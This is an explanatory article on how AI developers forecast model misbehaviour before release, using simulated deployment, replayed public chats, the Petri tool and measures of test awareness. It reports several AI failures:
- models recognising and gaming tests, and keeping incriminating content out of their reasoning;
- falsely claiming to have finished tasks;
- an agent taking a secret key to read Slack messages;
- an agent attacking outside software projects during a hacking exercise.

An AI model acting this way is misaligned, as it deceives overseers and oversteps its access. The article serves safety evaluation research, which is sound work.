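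Tools are harder to simulate when the model is an agent. An agent that edits files and calls other services may take hundreds of actions, each depending on the result of the last. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the test is supposed to predict, so a second language model generates the response to each action. When the researchers gave the second model only basic information, a judge mistook the simulated work for the real work 11.6% of the time. When they also gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to outside services, the figure rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce.

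This test was on OpenAI employees' coding work. It shows that one judge couldn't tell the difference, which is weaker evidence than a correct forecast.

### What a random sample misses

The method can find kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed, because software can search the simulated replies for anything odd. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and a search of simulated replies from that model would have found it before release. The researchers ran this search after the release, when they already knew what there was to find. For GPT-5.4, they found no new kind of misbehaviour in about 700,000 real conversations. They calculate that they would probably have caught anything more common than about 3 in 100,000, if their search detects every problem that appears at least ten times.

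OpenAI puts the method's limit in these experiments at about 1 failure in 200,000 messages and says that red-teaming is still necessary for rarer failures. Last month's conversations, like other logs, also contain few requests for things that only the new model can do.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers don't have ChatGPT's traffic, but they can replay conversations from WildChat, the public collection that WildTeaming mined for tactics. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) took about 100,000 WildChat conversations and had five OpenAI models write new final replies. They compared the rates of 19 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies with the rates in real use.

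WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024, and its users knew that the researchers would publish their conversations. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. Even so, 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The replayed conversations also revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at about the real rate.

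If a forecast can be off by a factor of 11, a prediction of 10 cases per 100,000 could mean anything from 1 to 110. Such a forecast can separate common failures from rare ones but can't show whether a new model is slightly better than the old one. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat to predict which of two models would show less of a given kind of misbehaviour, they were right 63.9% of the time. On their three models, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations. A rough estimate is still more useful to outsiders than to OpenAI, because outsiders don't have last month's real rates to fall back on.

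The predictions were much worse for the six kinds of misbehaviour that Sheahan and Carroll associate most with agents, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task. The average raw error for these six was about 37 times as large as for the others. Since 95% of all predictions were within a factor of 11, a few very large errors probably account for most of that average. WildChat's users were chatting with models that could do little on their own, so these conversations give a new model few chances to misreport what it has done.

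Outsiders also usually can't read a model's private reasoning. Hiding that reasoning from the grader raised the average error for dishonest and evasive behaviour only slightly, from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but it roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

### A synthetic test that gives almost the same ranking

Sheahan and Carroll also compared WildChat with prompts from Petri, an Anthropic tool. Petri uses a language model, rather than real users, to stage long conversations that tempt the target into serious misbehaviour, such as deceiving its users or resisting oversight. These conversations are very unlike a random sample of chats.

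The researchers sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies. GPT-5.4 Thinking judged whether each reply contained anything misaligned, without a list of what to look for. Eleven of the models also appeared in a published chart of Petri scores, and the two methods ranked them in almost the same order.

The rank correlation was 0.973, where 1 would mean identical rankings. With $d_i$ as the difference between a model's two ranks and $n$ as the number of models, the usual formula is:

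$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

For 11 models, a value of 0.973 means that the squared differences in rank add up to 6. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. Both figures would result if one model were two places higher in one ranking than in the other, and the two models it passed were each one place lower.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for why the WildChat and Petri results agree. WildChat may measure a general tendency to behave safely that also governs what a model does when the stakes are high, in which case ordinary chats would be an easy way to predict rare and serious failures. Or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as making things up or complying too readily, even though its scenarios target rarer ones. The agreement would then show only that both methods measure everyday quality. The researchers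 don't know which explanation is right.

Release dates may also explain some of the agreement. Both methods show a similar trend over time, and if newer models generally do better on everything, two quite different tests can produce similar rankings. Comparing models released in the same month would help rule this out.

Either way, the result supports using synthetic tests to rank models, but it doesn't show that they can predict how often a model will fail. Petri's scores could rank 11 models correctly without showing whether the best of them lies to one user in 1,000 or one in a million.

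The judge is an OpenAI model, so it may favour other OpenAI models. Repeating the comparison with o3 as the judge hardly changed the ranking of the 15 models, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this check doesn't rule out that bias.

### When the model can tell that it is a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a real user, in which case the test understates how often the model fails. OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of behavioural tests.

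Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether a conversation came from real use or a test. They also searched the model's reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and for any thoughts about how someone might grade or monitor it, which they call metagaming. The table gives the percentage of conversations for each measure:

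| | Real use | Deployment simulation | Traditional alignment tests | Traditional capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the model labels it a test | 5.38 | 5.12 | About 100 | 98.9 to 100 |
| The reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018 | 0.007 | 1.2 to 26.8 | 0 |
| The reasoning contains metagaming | 0.12 | 0.076 | 61.9 to 76.0 | 0.8 to 29.1 |

Simulated conversations were about as hard to recognise as real ones were. When the copy mistook real conversations for tests, the users were mostly trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

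The traditional tests were an easy comparison because they included competition maths problems, coding exercises and staged temptations to cheat, and the copy seems to have relied on obvious signs such as exam-style questions. A model that can label a test when asked also may not think about being tested during the task, as the zeros for capability tests show. The comparison left out Challenging Prompts and the fluent questions that AutoRed's attacker writes, so it doesn't show how recognisable those are.

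OpenAI notes that tests drawn from production traffic avoid the problem of models recognizing that they are being tested. Challenging Prompts may therefore show how the model normally behaves and still give a poor estimate of how often it fails. Realistic prompts help keep the model from recognizing a test, but they improve that estimate only if they are also representative.

The advantage may be shrinking for newer agents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation with 54,218 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to earlier agents. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original work. The judge picked Astra's simulated work as the real one 42.6% of the time, below the 50% expected if it couldn't tell the two apart.

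This makes Astra's good results harder to interpret. The monitor flagged 34 serious cases for Astra and 73 for Sol. Some were the kind of accident AutoElicit looks for, in which the request is harmless but the agent oversteps. In one, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. That is somewhat reassuring, but a model can notice a test without writing it down, and the same system card reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning.

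Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found awareness in 41.1% of its own Astra samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. It concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in those tests weren't substantial evidence either way.

Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. The UK's AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where it seemed to have internet access. When it wasn't told whether the internet was off limits, Astra engaged in the unwanted behaviour in 60 of 499 runs, including attacks on outside software projects. It often considered that the environment might be fake, so it may have attacked because it thought nobody would get hurt. The institute doesn't yet know how much this mattered, and points out that other models have done damage after wrongly calling parts of a real environment simulated.

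### Learning from how users react

Unlike prompts, real conversations include the user's reaction to the reply. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, used these reactions to look for failures that nobody had thought to list. A language model searched past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user was getting more upset or frustrated, then assessed whether ChatGPT had caused this. Software grouped the diagnoses into common themes.

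One user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data but didn't specify whether to clear a few cells or remove whole rows. ChatGPT wrote one that removed whole rows, didn't suggest a backup, and the user lost all their data. Another user waited for hours because ChatGPT promised to work in the background, which it couldn't do. In a third conversation, ChatGPT ended eight messages in a row by asking permission to take the next obvious step. Each question was harmless alone, so a grader that looks at one reply at a time would probably have passed all eight.

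Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to break OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour. Mood is therefore a useful but weak clue, and it works badly when the user is happy with a harmful answer. The search caught ChatGPT polishing a message that asked someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams, but only because the message itself sounded distressed. Sheahan calls this a fortunate catch.

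This kind of search also can't be done until people are using the model. In the Excel case, the fault became obvious only when the user ran the macro and complained. Deployment simulation stops after a single reply, so it produces no such complaint. The simulation could still help with the next model once someone adds the new kind of failure to the grader's list.

### Nobody outside OpenAI has checked the forecasts

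OpenAI tested its own models on its users' conversations and graded the replies with its own models. No outside group appears to have published a replication. The registered forecasts are public, so outsiders can check what the team predicted, but they can't rerun the simulation or count the real failures.

Using the same grader before and after release makes the comparison consistent but hides the grader's mistakes. If the grader misses half of all lies in both the simulated and the real conversations, the forecast will look accurate even though the true rate is twice as high. OpenAI had validated its graders for earlier system cards, but outsiders can't check how they perform on this traffic.

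In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI calls the method "still experimental" and reports that the estimates sometimes have significant biases. Another large developer could repeat the whole test on its own traffic. Williams and colleagues encourage other companies to measure how well public conversations predict their models' behaviour.
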